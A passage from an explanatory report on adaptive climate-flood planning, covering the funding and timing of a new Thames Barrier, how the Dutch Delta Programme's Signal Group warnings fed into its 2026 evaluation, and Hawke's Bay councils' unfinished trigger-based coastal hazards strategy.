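The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimates that the plan will cost £16.2 billion between 2023 and 2100, including a replacement for the barrier by 2070. That is an average of about £210 million a year, compared with about £45 million a year for TEAM2100. The estimate has risen by around 50 per cent since 2012 because of inflation, because the defences are deteriorating faster than expected, and because the agency now understands them better. The agency acknowledges that the government's usual flood grants will not be enough.

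More recent figures are higher. The £20 billion that officials mentioned to the Financial Times would pay for the barrier alone. Rosanes reports that earlier public estimates for the barrier were between £6 billion and £9 billion. BusinessLDN, which represents London companies, estimates that maintaining and upgrading the defences over the next 15 years will cost £14 billion to £22 billion. These estimates cover different work and periods, and may use prices from different years, so they cannot be compared exactly. Even so, the agency clearly needs far more money than it spent in the first decade, and may need it sooner than it thought in 2023.

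The Environment Agency promised to publish an investment strategy by 2025 that would propose how to pay for a new barrier. In May 2026 its funding page, last updated in April 2023, still contained that promise. BusinessLDN describes a discussion it held with the agency and the engineering firm AtkinsRéalis, at which levies on property, contributions from businesses and developers, and charges linked to insurance were all still possibilities. The participants thought the engineering was not the obstacle and the harder question was who should pay. Rosanes reports that in August 2026 the agency was still "exploring options for funding".

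The agency had set itself other tasks for 2025. It carried out the next review of its indicators. It also promised a roadmap of the steps needed to reach a decision on the barrier, but there is no sign that it has published one, though it may have an internal version. The agency seems to have been most reliable about the monitoring, which it can do largely with its own staff and contractors. But the funding strategy needs agreement from ministers, councils and the businesses that would have to contribute.

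The plan's outside advisers anticipated this problem. According to UK Climate Risk, they wrote to the environment secretary asking not only for the review of third-party defences but also for a long-term funding solution and statutory force for the plan in spatial planning. Hassall (2023) confirms that the plan is non-statutory. Without that status, the agency has to argue its case with councils and developers, as it did near the barrier when it objected to ground-floor homes. Baroness Brown, who chairs the advisers, was still asking for statutory status when she gave evidence to MPs in January 2025, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2025).

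### Has flexibility become an excuse for delay?

A critic of adaptive planning could make a good case from the Thames. In 2012 the government approved a plan that put off the most expensive decision until 2050. In 2023 the agency brought that decision forward to 2040, but it also widened the choice. The original plan had favoured either upgrading the present barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. The agency found that the costs and benefits of the options were closer than it had thought, and kept all of them open, including a barrier at Gravesend Reach and a scheme to store floodwater on marshes. It plans to review them by 2030. Officials had a respectable reason to wait for better information at each stage, but if the barrier has to be ready by 2050, they have already waited too long.

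Postponing a £20 billion barrier by ten years would also save about £5 billion at the 3 per cent return used in the first section, if the price stayed the same. But the public estimates for this barrier have more than doubled. Part of that increase may be general inflation, which would have affected an earlier barrier too, but the rest could easily cancel out the saving.

The best argument for the agency's reviews is that they have made the timetable more urgent. The 2023 update brought two major deadlines forward and postponed none, even though the monitoring had given the agency grounds to postpone the first round of work downstream. The update gave 27 years' notice of the new upstream deadline and 17 years' notice of the new decision date. Under a fixed schedule, landowners might have gone on believing they had until 2065.

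The Thames Barrier's designers gave it a useful life of 60 years, based on climate assumptions from the early 1970s. GIZ explains that they recommended a major review partway through, because those assumptions were uncertain and a replacement would take decades. The early review worked as intended, since the project that produced the present plan began in 2003, well before the barrier was due to reach the end of its life in 2030. But the agency then concluded that the barrier could last until 2070, which made it reasonable to leave the decision until 2050. If officials now think the barrier will last only until 2050 or 2060, a careful review was partly responsible for the delay.

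The criticism seems fairer when applied to what happens after a review. The agency can change a date in its plan, but it cannot make the Treasury pay for a barrier, and it cannot easily make hundreds of landowners build higher walls. A plan with fixed dates would have faced the same difficulties, but adaptive planning may have made them easier to ignore, since a minister who knows that a deadline can move has less reason to spend money now. The evidence from one estuary is not enough to show how much difference that made. The London Climate Resilience Review (2024) lists the 2040, 2050 and 2070 deadlines just before quoting the new government's complaint that its predecessors had been "buffeted about by events", which is a risk for either kind of plan.

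The agency has to reassess its options for the barrier and has promised to begin the next full review of the plan, both by 2030. That is also the last safe year to decide on a barrier that takes 30 years and has to be ready by 2060. If the officials are right about the date, the agency and the government will need to use the reassessment to choose a barrier and agree how to pay for it, ten years before the plan requires them to.

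## Have warning signals changed the Dutch Delta Programme?

The Environment Agency both monitors the Thames estuary and revises the plan for it, whereas the Dutch have split these jobs. A panel of experts called the Signal Group looks for changes that might require a different national plan, and the government decides how to respond. The panel's most prominent warning was that the sea might rise faster after 2050. Six years of government research followed, and the official who heads the programme did not propose a major change of course until September 2026, in an evaluation that takes place every six years anyway.

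### How a warning can reach the minister

The Delta Programme (Deltaprogramma) is the Dutch national plan for flood protection, fresh water and adapting towns and countryside to climate change. The Delta Commissioner, currently Co Verdaas, heads the programme and draws up the plan with ministries, provinces, municipalities and the water boards, the regional authorities that manage many of the dikes. The cabinet sends parliament a new version every September, as the Water Act requires, and explains what it will do with the Commissioner's advice, as in its letter in Deltaprogramma (2025). The Commissioner proposes measures, but the minister and the other authorities decide on them.

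The Delta Programme's main long-term choices date from 2014. That year, according to a budget document of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government adopted national "delta decisions" and a preferred strategy for each region, and included both in the national water plan. Each preferred strategy guides the region's works until 2050, and the authorities intend to follow it unless something changes.

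The Delta Fund pays for many of the works. It can carry a surplus or shortfall into the next year, unlike an ordinary ministry budget, so a delayed project can keep its money, according to a budget published in the government's official publications (Officiële bekendmakingen). The water boards pay half the cost of strengthening the main dikes they manage. The Dutch therefore have a standing arrangement for funding flood works, while the Environment Agency is still looking for one.

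The Commissioner can propose a change of strategy in any year, and every six years he and his partners re-examine all the decisions and strategies. Informally, they leave changes to the six-year review unless one has to be made sooner. The first review ran from 2018 to 2020 and the second ended in 2026. In 2016 an independent committee judged that the whole system had worked very well, the minister told parliament (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Milieu, *Evaluatie Deltawet waterveiligheid en zoetwatervoorziening*, 2016). But the Signal Group started only in 2017, so that judgement does not cover how the programme handles the group's warnings.

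### Eight indicators and a panel of volunteers

The Signal Group is supposed to advise the Commissioner every autumn on changes in the climate, land use, research, politics and public attitudes. Its first members came from the national weather institute, the statistics office, the environmental assessment agency, the agency that runs the main waterways, Wageningen University and the water research institute Deltares. The infrastructure ministry sends an observer. Marjolijn Haasnoot, who led much of the work on adaptive pathways described in the first section, is a member.

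No reading of the Signal Group's indicators obliges anyone to take a decision, unlike the binding Dutch standards for dikes and the coastline. The minister has to answer the Delta Commissioner but not the group. The Commissioner can repeat the group's warnings in his own advice to the cabinet, as he did with its 2021 report, but his response to the group can take time. When he received that report, he promised a response for the following spring, according to the Delta Programme.

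The Commissioner's annual report published in 2018 has an annex on the group's eight indicators (Deltaprogramma). These were presumably the eight subjects of the group's advice that year: sea level, extreme flows in the Rhine and Meuse, waterlogging, drought, heat stress, land use, economic value and population. *Resultaten externe evaluatie Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma en aanbevelingen voor vervolg* (Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk, 2022) reports that the group then failed to monitor them systematically. The members' own institutes measure most of these things, but nobody regularly compared all eight with the plan to see whether it still fitted.

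The Signal Group's secretary commissioned this evaluation for the group. Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk interviewed 15 people and sent a survey to between 3,500 and 4,000 people who work on the programme or follow it. About 4 per cent (152 people) replied, and two-thirds of them did not know the group. People who had heard of it were probably more likely to reply, so the proportion of all those surveyed who did not know it may be higher. One interviewee called the group the best-kept secret in The Hague. The evaluators thought it might be better known abroad, where its members had described it in two scientific papers.

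Everyone interviewed wanted some kind of warning system, but six seriously doubted the group's value in its existing form. Another six wanted small improvements. The rest thought it far too weak, and one of them complained that people received a signal and then waited to see what happened. The evaluators expected the ministry to resist a more permanent institution. Another interviewee warned that the programme might end up paying for an organisation that kept urging it to do more.

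The Signal Group had few resources. Members did much of the work on top of their normal jobs, and their institutes could claim at most €10,000 for anything extra. One interviewee pointed out that no member was an expert on Antarctica, although the warning about the sea depended heavily on how the Antarctic ice might behave. The group itself had noticed that it had no direct link with the six-yearly evaluation, which was a serious gap because that is when the authorities are most likely to change a strategy.

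In March 2024 the Commissioner decided to keep the organisation light and reaffirmed its original task, including the annual advice (Deltaprogramma (2024)). He also permanently broadened its scope, and the public health institute and the social research office joined. By then Petersen was chairing the group and Susan van 't Klooster, who had helped with the evaluation, had joined its core team, so somebody else should judge whether their recommendations worked.

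The group has published one advisory report since those decisions, in November 2024. The Delta Programme lists none for 2023 or 2025, and there is no sign of one from 2026. The gaps may be deliberate, because Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk had suggested skipping some years and concentrating on the six-yearly evaluation. But a report would have been especially useful in 2025 and 2026, when officials were preparing that evaluation. Officials may have got the same information from a separate survey of new developments that Deltares wrote for the evaluation.

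### The warning about the sea

The group's warning about sea-level rise developed over several years:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | The Signal Group draws attention to a high-end scenario for sea level in 2100 |
| 2018 | It warns that the rise may accelerate |
| 2019 | The minister starts the Sea Level Rise Knowledge Programme |
| 2020 | The first six-yearly evaluation reports its results |
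| 2023 | The ministry publishes the research programme's interim findings |
| 2026 | The research programme ends, and the second evaluation reports its results |

This signal concerned a possible acceleration after 2050 and did not come from an indicator crossing an agreed value. The evaluators classed it as both a physical change and a change in scientific knowledge. Unlike a tide gauge, an expert panel can warn of something that scientists expect but nobody has yet measured, though such a warning, like the Thames projections, is easy to dispute.

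According to the interviews, ministry officials strongly doubted that such a weak signal justified even studying whether to change existing decisions. The Commissioner and the ministry nevertheless agreed to start a joint research programme and use its results in the evaluation due in 2026. This looks like a compromise in which the Commissioner got a proper investigation and the ministry did not have to reopen its decisions for several years.

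The Delta Programme credits the Signal Group with prompting the research. Some interviewees agreed, but others said the idea was already being worked on and the group was only one of many calling for it. Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk left the question open, noting that many sources of information influence such decisions. So even in the group's best-known success, it is uncertain how much the warning influenced the decision.

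The first evaluation came too soon to use the research. It produced updated delta decisions and strategies, but the title of that year's report described the work towards a climate-proof country as "koersvast", or on a steady course (Deltaprogramma (2020)). The warning does not appear to have led to any major change of strategy before 2026.

### What six years of research found

The research programme's main conclusion was that the Netherlands can remain safe and liveable for the next 100 to 150 years even if the sea rises considerably, provided the country prepares in time. The researchers based this on a rise of between 1 and 3 m by 2200, and also tested a rise of 5 m in case the Antarctic ice sheet becomes unstable. These findings appear in *Advies Eindrapport Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging* (2026), a review of the programme's final report by ENW, a network of flood specialists that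 advises the ministry.

The researchers explored strengthening the country's present line of defence, building further out to sea, letting sand and silt raise the coast as the water rises, and adapting how people use the land. ENW expected every region to need a mixture of these approaches, and almost every part of the country to go on needing flood defences. Near Rotterdam, one option is to close the Nieuwe Waterweg, the open channel between the port and the sea.

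The ministry also made some progress towards thresholds and decision dates. The final report indicates which measures the present approach would require at a given rise in sea level, and in what period. In 2025 the ministry commissioned a set of adaptation pathways and had a report on the timing of decisions. ENW's *Advies Tijdlijnen Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging* (2026) discusses that report. Planners need this information to work out when a decision is due.

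However, ENW criticised the final report for putting its conclusions mostly in words. The report used "greater" dozens of times without giving even a rough size, so readers could not tell whether it meant an increase of 1 per cent or a hundredfold, and planners could not use those findings to calculate a trigger.

The costs were also unclear. The researchers had concluded that people could safely stay where they are, but that some might have to move after 2200. ENW asked whether anyone had compared the costs and benefits of this, because 2200 is not very far away for a city. If people will probably have to leave a low-lying district by then, it may be cheaper to build the next district on higher ground now.

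ENW said the findings had not surprised it, but it was pleased that the researchers had studied several possible futures. It recommended a further research programme to work out a few complete strategies, with costs and benefits, and some pilot projects. So seven or eight years after the initial call to reconsider existing decisions, the warning had led to a recommendation for more research.

### A second warning, from the rivers

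The group's next strong signal, based on measurements, was that low river flows in north-west Europe were declining (Petersen, van ’t Klooster and Schasfoort, 2024, *Advies Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma 2024*). Flows vary so much from year to year that a trend is hard to detect at a single gauge, so Deltares researchers combined data from ten rivers with a similar climate. They found a marked decline in low flows, mostly since the mid-1990s, and no increase in high flows.

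The Rhine's average summer flow already seemed to be at or below the bottom of the range that one of the dry climate scenarios gives for 2050. But the Meuse was still within its expected range, and one measure of very low flow was less dry than in the scenarios.

Petersen and colleagues recommended more monitoring and research to find out whether other drought indicators showed the same change, and how much of the change came from people taking more water out of the rivers. The answers might justify revising the programme's scenarios and carrying out freshwater measures earlier.

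Asking about the cause is reasonable, because a government might respond differently to heavy water use upstream than to a drier climate. But many of the measures, such as storing water in the regions, would help in either case. Another exceptional drought followed in the summer of 2026, when fresh water ran short and salt water pushed inland.

By that time the Dutch already had a freshwater programme, and its main problem was delay. In *Zorgen over zoetwater* (2026), the Algemene Rekenkamer, the national court of audit, found that nearly three-quarters of the measures it examined from the first phase (2015 to 2021) had fallen behind during implementation. It concluded that the delays were raising costs and adding to the damage, and that the minister was giving too little direction. A better indicator would not have prevented the delays or made the minister give more direction.

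Some freshwater works did go well. The authorities have been enlarging an emergency supply route through the centre of the country in steps, from about 7 to 15 cubic metres a second. According to the Delta Programme, they had finished nine of the ten parts when they began the last in 2023. The project shows that the programme can build in stages, but the authorities had already planned the expansion and did not wait for a signal.

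### A change of course, on schedule

The programme's annual reports became more urgent before the second evaluation. The 2025 edition has a section titled "Not a choice but a necessity: altering our approach to water" (Delta Programme (2024)). In the 2026 edition, the Commissioner advised the authorities to start exploring how to pay for the work in the long term (Deltaprogramma (2025)).

The evaluation itself appeared in September 2026, and its conclusion was that continuing on the present course was not an option. Verdaas and his partners said that the climate was changing faster than expected and that land was becoming scarcer. Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026) sets out the main proposals:

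| Subject | Proposal | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Maeslant barrier, near Rotterdam | Replace it eventually | Preparations have to start now |
| Mouth of the Rhine and Meuse | Decide whether to intervene in the open channel | More research on keeping out salt water |
| IJmuiden and the Afsluitdijk, a dam across the north | Install large new pumps | The government has to find billions of euros |
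| IJsselmeer | Adjust the lake's level in steps to supply more fresh water | Water boards and marinas have to adapt |
| Rivers | Widen them at bottlenecks | Authorities have to reserve land soon |

These are much larger changes than a research programme. The first section described two alternatives for the IJsselmeer, using pumps to hold it at its present level or letting it rise. The Commissioner now wants to adjust the lake's level and eventually add pumps as well. At Rotterdam, he wants to work towards a decision that would greatly affect the port's future.

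The evidence that the Signal Group caused these proposals is weaker. Officials had planned to use the sea-level research in the evaluation, so the warning probably influenced what they proposed, but it did not bring the evaluation forward. Some of the works would also have been necessary without any warning. The pumping and sluice complex at IJmuiden, for example, has reached the end of its technical life, or will very soon, and replacing it will cost between €1.4 billion and €2.3 billion, according to the minister's answers to the Tweede Kamer. Faster climate change may mean that the new pumps have to be larger.

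The evaluation left many of the hardest choices for later. According to Deltaprogramma (2025), a web page updated in September 2026, the partners cannot make every choice now. They have drawn up a "development agenda" and a "knowledge agenda" to prepare for the large decisions, and a third agenda to ensure that governments and water boards write the agreements into their own policies. Deltaprogramma (2026), the summary of the 2027 programme, still leaves open what the choices are for the future of the storm surge barriers. It also calls for keeping land beside all the large waters free for stronger dikes, but this will restrict builders only once the responsible authorities put it into their plans.

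Verdaas also said the Netherlands had to raise its spending on flood defences, fresh water and climate-proofing to at least 2 per cent of national income, according to *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The country now spends about 1 per cent, or just over €11 billion a year, so the cabinet would have to find at least another €11 billion annually.

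The first budget news after the evaluation was not encouraging. In October 2026 the minister, Vincent Karremans, set out his priorities in *Prioritering en perspectief Mobiliteits- en Deltafonds* (2026), a letter about the Delta Fund and the fund for roads and railways. He began with the bridges, tunnels, locks and flood defences of the 1950s to 1970s, which now need renewal. Kostić, a member of parliament, objected that from 2033 he was taking money from a programme for the country's large waters and moving €567 million to the repair of concrete structures. Karremans replied in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Kostić over de prioritering* (2026) that the need for much more maintenance money had been clear for years.

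The programme that would lose money mainly restores nature and water quality, so this was not a cut to dike funding. Some of the concrete may be part of flood defences. But the minister was moving money between urgent needs a few weeks after Verdaas had asked him to double the total.

### Has research become a way to avoid deciding?

The group's signals have usually led to more research. Research followed the warning about the sea, and the group itself recommended research on the rivers. The second evaluation proposed physical works but also added a knowledge agenda.

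The 2024 advice also discussed a possible collapse of the Atlantic circulation that brings warm water to Europe, which would cool the Netherlands and raise the sea level further. In 2021 the UN's climate panel had medium confidence that no abrupt collapse would happen before 2100. A later Danish study gave a central estimate of 2057, with a range of 2025 to 2095. Researchers in Utrecht put the chance of a collapse before 2050 at 60 per cent unless emissions fall sharply. These estimates differ too much to justify redesigning the coast. Petersen and colleagues asked for permanent monitoring and for the next set of scenarios to include a possible collapse, and there is little else to do about such an uncertain warning.

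The sea-level research can also be defended against its critics. The warning concerned the period after 2050, and a rise of 1 m requires very different works from a rise of 3 m. Closing Rotterdam's channel to the sea too early could badly harm the port for little benefit. The research may also have been politically useful. In about 2018 the ministry doubted that it needed to study changes to its decisions at all, but by 2026 its own programme had concluded that the country would be safe only if it prepared in time.

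Whether six years of research delayed the Dutch too long depends largely on when their storm surge barriers need replacing. The Delta Programme expects them to reach the end of their lives in the second half of the century. Suppose that replacing the Maeslant barrier takes 30 years, as a new Thames Barrier might. The Dutch would have until 2040 to decide if they need the new barrier in 2070, and the research would have done no harm. But if they need it in 2055, the decision was due in 2025, before the researchers had finished.

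Research will not necessarily make the decision easier. ENW acknowledged that studies of sea-level rise also show where uncertainty remains or even grows. It still called developing usable knowledge a "no regret" measure, though as a network of flood specialists it has an obvious interest in flood research. The sea-level programme had an end date and an evaluation due to use its results. But it seems to have lacked an advance agreement on which findings would oblige the minister to change a strategy, and without one, an official who dislikes the conclusion can ask for another study.

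Delay does the most harm where land needed for flood protection is put to other uses. ENW warned that engineers can still find technical solutions if there is enough free space beside the present defences, but that houses and businesses may already occupy the land needed for a wider river or a broader coast. Reserving land prevents its owners from building on it. But the reservations the Commissioner requested in 2026 do not depend on knowing how the Antarctic ice will behave, so the government could have pursued them while the research was under way.

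## Did New Zealand councils put signals and triggers into use?

New Zealand's central government gives advice on adaptive planning, but local councils have to write the plans and work out how to pay for them, whereas the Dutch have a national commissioner and a national fund for flood works. The best-documented attempt in New Zealand is in Hawke's Bay, on the east coast of the North Island, where three councils began work on a coastal strategy in 2014. They chose pathways and drafted thresholds but put off setting signals and triggers. In January 2025 the regional council decided not to carry out the strategy in its existing form.

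### Ten steps, none of them compulsory

The Ministry for the Environment has advised councils on coastal hazards and climate change since 2001. In 2017 it recommended adaptive pathways and set out a cycle of ten steps for planning them. Lawrence and Bell kept the cycle in the 2024 edition:

| Question | Steps |
|---|---|
| What is happening? | 1. Set the context; 2. Assess sea-level rise and hazards |
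| What matters most? | 3. Establish values and objectives; 4. Assess vulnerability and risk |
| What can we do about it? | 5. Identify options and pathways; 6. Evaluate them |
| How can we implement the strategy? | 7. Develop the strategy, with its signals and triggers; 8. Implement it |
| How is it working? | 9. Monitor; 10. Review and adjust |

Councils set signals and triggers in step 7, after assessing hazards, consulting residents and comparing options. They may take the steps in another order, but a council that follows the listed order can work for years before it has any signals or triggers to compare its measurements with.

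Many of the changes in 2024 were scientific. Lawrence and Bell added newer sea-level projections, better advice on monitoring, and the government's directions on which climate scenarios to use. The most important addition for calculating triggers is an estimate of how fast the land is rising or sinking along each part of the coast. If the sea rises 5 mm a year and the land under a town sinks 3 mm, the sea rises 8 mm a year relative to the town, or 16 cm instead of 10 cm over a 20-year lead time. The estimates came from only eight years of satellite data, and other scientists were still reviewing the method, so Lawrence and Bell told councils to use other evidence as well.

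The guidance does not change the law, and councils can use whatever method suits their area. They must follow the New Zealand Coastal Policy Statement of 2010, which requires them to identify areas at risk and assess that risk over at least 100 years. Setting and monitoring triggers is only a recommendation from Lawrence and Bell, who leave the monitoring to councils and advise them to involve residents.

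### Nine pathways for one coast

The Hawke's Bay strategy covers the coast between Clifton and Tangoio, including the city of Napier. Nearly 8,000 homes there are less than 1.5 m above the spring high-tide mark, according to *Challenges with implementing the Clifton to Tangoio Coastal Hazards Strategy 2120* (2020), a case study the Ministry for the Environment prepared with the regional council.

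Hawke's Bay Regional Council, Napier City Council and Hastings District Council formed a joint committee with three Māori organisations. In January 2017, two panels of residents, Māori representatives, business people and officials began working out how to respond to coastal hazards. The ministry published its new guidance the same year, and the panels switched to adaptive pathways partway through. Nobody had used this approach for coastal hazards in New Zealand before, according to Hawke's Bay Regional Council's *Meeting of the Clifton to Tangoio Coastal Hazards Strategy Joint Committee* (2024), an agenda with staff reports. The staff recalled designing the process as they carried it out.

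The panels had unusually good help from the research team that introduced them to the method, which included Lawrence and Bell. *From guidance to practice* (Lawrence, Bell and colleagues, 2019) described the strategy as a significant opportunity to learn about managing the coast. A lack of expert advice therefore seems unlikely to explain the later delays.

The panels concentrated on nine stretches of coast that needed a response most urgently. They compared six pathways for each, as Hawke's Bay Regional Council's *Clifton to Tangoio Coastal Hazards Strategy* explains, ranging from little or no intervention to sea walls and managed retreat, which means moving people and buildings away from the hazard. Traverse Environmental's *Adaptation Thresholds Development Report* (2022) gives the recommended pathways as revised in 2021:

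| Stretch of coast | 0–20 years | 20–50 years | 50–100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clifton | Keep present measures | Sea wall | Managed retreat |
| Te Awanga | Top up beach, add groynes | Top up beach, keep groynes | Top up beach, keep groynes |
| Haumoana | Top up beach, add groynes | Top up beach, keep groynes | Managed retreat |
| Clive / East Clive | Keep present measures | Top up beach, add groynes | Move defences inland or managed retreat |
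| Ahuriri | Keep present measures | Sea wall | Sea wall |
| Pandora | Keep present measures | Storm surge barrier | Storm surge barrier |
| Westshore | Top up beach | Top up beach, add structures to hold it | Top up beach, keep structures |
| Bay View | Keep present measures or top up beach | Top up beach, add structures to hold it | Top up beach, keep structures |
| Whirinaki | Keep present measures or top up beach | Top up beach, add structures to hold it | Sea wall |

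Topping up a beach means adding gravel or sand, and groynes are low barriers that help keep it there. The councils can change both the actions and their timing if conditions change. But until somebody sets the triggers, the councils have only the periods in the table for deciding when to act, which is close to the fixed schedule that adaptive planning was supposed to replace.

### Thresholds without triggers

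The councils next had to work out when to move from one action to another. Tom FitzGerald, a coastal consultant, looked for places that had already done this, and Traverse Environmental published his review with its own report. Some places had documented trigger points, but as of May 2021 he had found no example of anyone developing signals, triggers and thresholds for natural hazards and then using them.

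The Hawke's Bay team therefore had no working system to copy. It followed advice from the Deep South Challenge, a national research programme, whose *Supporting decision making through adaptive tools in a changing climate* (2021) divides the job into 13 tasks. The team started with thresholds. In separate workshops, residents and council staff listed what coastal flooding and erosion could do to the area. The team kept the measurable consequences that coastal hazards directly cause.

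The result was 21 proposed thresholds, eight for the whole coast and 13 for particular places. They include:

| Proposed threshold | Who would monitor it |
|---|---|
| Flooding cuts an essential service to most of a community for at least 48 hours, more than once in 5 years | Regional council and the local city or district council |
| Coastal flooding or erosion causes a civil defence emergency more than once in 10 years | Civil Defence |
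| Coastal flooding or erosion seriously injures or kills anyone | Civil Defence |
| Half of properties cannot get building insurance for coastal hazards | Regional council |
| Half of residents report "property purgatory": damage, or the prospect of it, with no certainty of recovering their losses | Regional council |
| Erosion at Whirinaki cuts road access for most of the community | Hastings District Council |

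Residents want to avoid these outcomes, so the council has to decide well before any of them happens. The ministry was unclear about this in its 2020 case study. It described a trigger as a threshold showing that the current solution is insufficient, such as half a metre of flooding on a spring high tide. A council that used this definition would begin planning a new sea wall when the old one was already inadequate.

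Some of the thresholds would also be slow to register a change. If a flood that cuts off services for two days had a 25 per cent chance of happening each year, it would happen every four years on average, which is already more often than residents said they would accept. Yet the council would see a breach in only about 37 per cent of five-year periods, because a breach requires two or more years with such a flood.

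The survey thresholds have a different weakness, which is that people may get used to flooding. FitzGerald describes American research in which people posted less about floods on social media over two to eight years as the floods became more common. If the same happened in Hawke's Bay, flooding could get steadily worse without the share of residents who call it unacceptable ever reaching half.

The consultancy Traverse Environmental reported that work on signals and triggers had begun. It proposed a public website with a map showing each one as green, amber or red. It put the lead time at months for adding gravel, years for a structure on the shore, and probably at least ten years for managed retreat.

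By August 2024 the staff had paused this work until the regional council adopted the strategy and confirmed the thresholds. They had some reason to wait, since changing a threshold would also change its trigger. The thresholds did not yet reflect Māori views, and the team still had to test them with the wider community. But the pause left the coast without an agreed warning system for as long as the council delayed, and there is no sign that the work has resumed.

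The regional council has kept surveying the shape of its beaches, and in 2024 it was about to introduce CoastSnap, which collects photographs of the shore from the public. Its scientists also reviewed a draft plan for monitoring coastal wildlife and habitats, but staff found the recommended monitoring too expensive. Hawke's Bay therefore passes part of the first test, because people are measuring the coast, but it has no agreed signals to establish which measurement should prompt the next discussion.

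### Who pays for a groyne?

Several overlapping laws give both regional councils and city or district councils duties concerning natural hazards. When the ministry interviewed officials in 2019, the three Hawke's Bay councils could not agree which of them had the main responsibility, or which should charge its ratepayers (local property taxpayers) for the part of the works that benefits the general public. The total cost was estimated in 2016 at NZ$130 million to NZ$285 million over 100 years. Officials worried that their decision would set a national precedent.

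A 2021 review by Raynor Asher helped settle which council should lead. Hawke's Bay Regional Council says it was best placed to collect the money and run the work, and in 2022 the three councils agreed to this in principle. The Office of the Auditor-General then advised that formal consultation on the new role required a complete funding model, which the councils did not have. The regional council held a more general consultation instead and found good support for it taking the lead. The joint committee went back to working out how to divide the cost.

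The committee finished its draft strategy in August 2024. According to RNZ's *Coastal erosion* (2024), it concluded that "trigger points" for action had already passed at Haumoana, Te Awanga, Westshore and Bay View. The staff had not set any formal triggers, so the committee seems to have meant that the need for protection was already obvious, as houses at Haumoana were falling into the sea.

Construction for the four places could cost more than NZ$34.2 million. The committee proposed that homeowners in the affected areas pay 70 per cent (about NZ$23.9 million), ratepayers in the district 25 per cent (about NZ$8.6 million), and the whole region 5 per cent (about NZ$1.7 million). This split follows the principle that those who benefit should pay, but it puts most of the cost on people whose houses are already losing their protection from the sea.

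The councils had asked for national help with this question. The ministry's case study recommended that central government consider a cost-sharing protocol and consider contributing money itself. In July 2024 the joint committee's leaders had ten minutes to explain their difficulties to Parliament's inquiry into climate adaptation. *Councils favour DAPP to get on with adaptation at the local level*, by the law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts, reports that the government later confirmed that adaptation was a critical challenge and that action was a priority.

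### A vote to wait

The joint committee had asked the regional council to finish consulting the public by March 2025. In January the council voted not to proceed with the strategy "in its current form". It cited the cost, the ability of households and communities to pay, and the need to concentrate on recovery from Cyclone Gabrielle, which had devastated parts of the North Island two years earlier (Hawke's Bay Regional Council, 2025). The vote was unanimous (Hamilton-Irvine, 2025, in *Hawke's Bay*). Jerf van Beek, who chaired the joint committee, supported the delay but called it "not ideal".

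None of these reasons involved doubt about the danger to the coast. The council had a serious competing claim on its money, and a well-founded decision to wait can pass the third test if a trigger prompted it. But the question went to councillors because the committee had completed a document, and no indicator affected the timing, so Hawke's Bay does not pass the test.

The council has since spent heavily on river flooding. *Hawke's Bay council records biggest capital programme* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that it invested NZ$58 million in flood resilience in the year to mid-2026 and completed works at Waiohiki and Ōmāhu. The full programme of river works after the cyclone comes to more than NZ$250 million, about seven times the upper estimate for the four coastal places. *River flooding v ocean flooding* (Hall, 2026) reports that beachfront homeowners wanted a "fair go". Councillors disagreed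 about whether the comparison with river flooding was reasonable, and Hawke's Bay Today described a clash over it between van Beek and his colleague Neil Kirton.

There is a good case for dealing with the rivers first, because they had just flooded people's homes. The council completed some of its river works about three years after the cyclone, while more than a decade of planning for a gradual hazard had not produced an adopted strategy. Hawke's Bay Regional Council says in *Development of the Clifton to Tangoio Coastal Hazards Strategy 2120* that the work went more slowly than expected, partly because it met certain problems before other councils and the central government did.

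The council consulted residents again in late 2025. Residents said the coast mattered to more than the owners of beachfront homes, but they disagreed about how to share the costs, as van Beek explained in Scoop's *Communities Have Told Regional Council What Matters Most*. In March 2026 the council opened a second survey on who should pay, and more than 200 people responded. Hawke's Bay Regional Council's *Community asked how coastal hazard risks should be funded* (2026) describes the strategy as a "trigger-based approach". Local focus groups and a community reference group are also advising the council, which intends to use the results in its 2027 long-term plan.

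Councils must update these ten-year spending plans every three years. If the strategy misses the 2027 plan, its next regular chance will be in 2030, although the council could amend the plan in between. The council should also add three years to the lead time for any trigger it eventually sets, because work may have to wait that long for money if a beach survey shows that the trigger has been reached just after the budget closes.

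### Works that did not wait

Some protection work has gone ahead without the strategy. Hawke's Bay Regional Council's *What happens next* lists gravel and sand for Westshore, rock walls in three places, repairs to beach crests and a river groyne, and a new wall to protect the lagoon at Te Awanga. Hastings District Council is responsible for the lagoon wall and had agreed to put NZ$730,000 towards its first stage. These are physical works of the kind the fourth test requires, but they were not prompted by triggers, because the councils never set any.

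Under the older system, the Hastings district council could decide on a single wall at Clifton through its ordinary budget while the three councils were still arguing about a system for the whole coast. Councillors voted for the wall through their annual plan, subject to consents from the regional council, according to Scoop's *Clifton sea wall will protect precious coastline*. They wanted to protect access to a boat ramp, a camping ground and the route to a tourist attraction. The limestone wall was meant to last more than 50 years. The recommended pathway for Clifton keeps the present measures for the first 20 years and has a sea wall after that, though the panels may have counted this wall among the present measures.

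At Westshore, the existing consent allowed staff to add 30,000 cubic metres of gravel a year to the beach, but the strategy would need about 40,000. The consent was due for renewal anyway, so staff proposed applying for the larger amount. They would then not need another consent if the council approved the strategy, which would shorten the lead time without committing anyone to buying the extra gravel.

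### Drafts from Coromandel and Kāpiti

Thames-Coromandel, a district further north, has gone further than Hawke's Bay in setting out triggers in writing. Its draft pathways chart possible actions against thresholds, signals and triggers. Royal HaskoningDHV's *How do we get it done?* explains that the engineering firm's team defined the threshold for each action, then proposed its trigger and signal. These can be physical (such as a change in the shoreline), social or based on time. Erosion drives the next action at Whangapoua Beach, while a storm and the resulting flooding drive it at Ohuka (Brophys Beach).

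An erosion trigger can use the same calculation as the invented town's sea wall, with distance instead of height. Suppose residents will not accept the shoreline coming within 10 m of their houses, the shoreline retreats by half a metre a year, and moving the houses takes ten years. The trigger is then 15 m. But erosion often comes in bursts. If the shoreline is 15.5 m away and a storm takes 6 m of beach in one night, the shoreline passes both the trigger and the 10 m threshold that night. The council would need to add a margin for storms, and a wider margin means asking people to move while the sea still looks far away.

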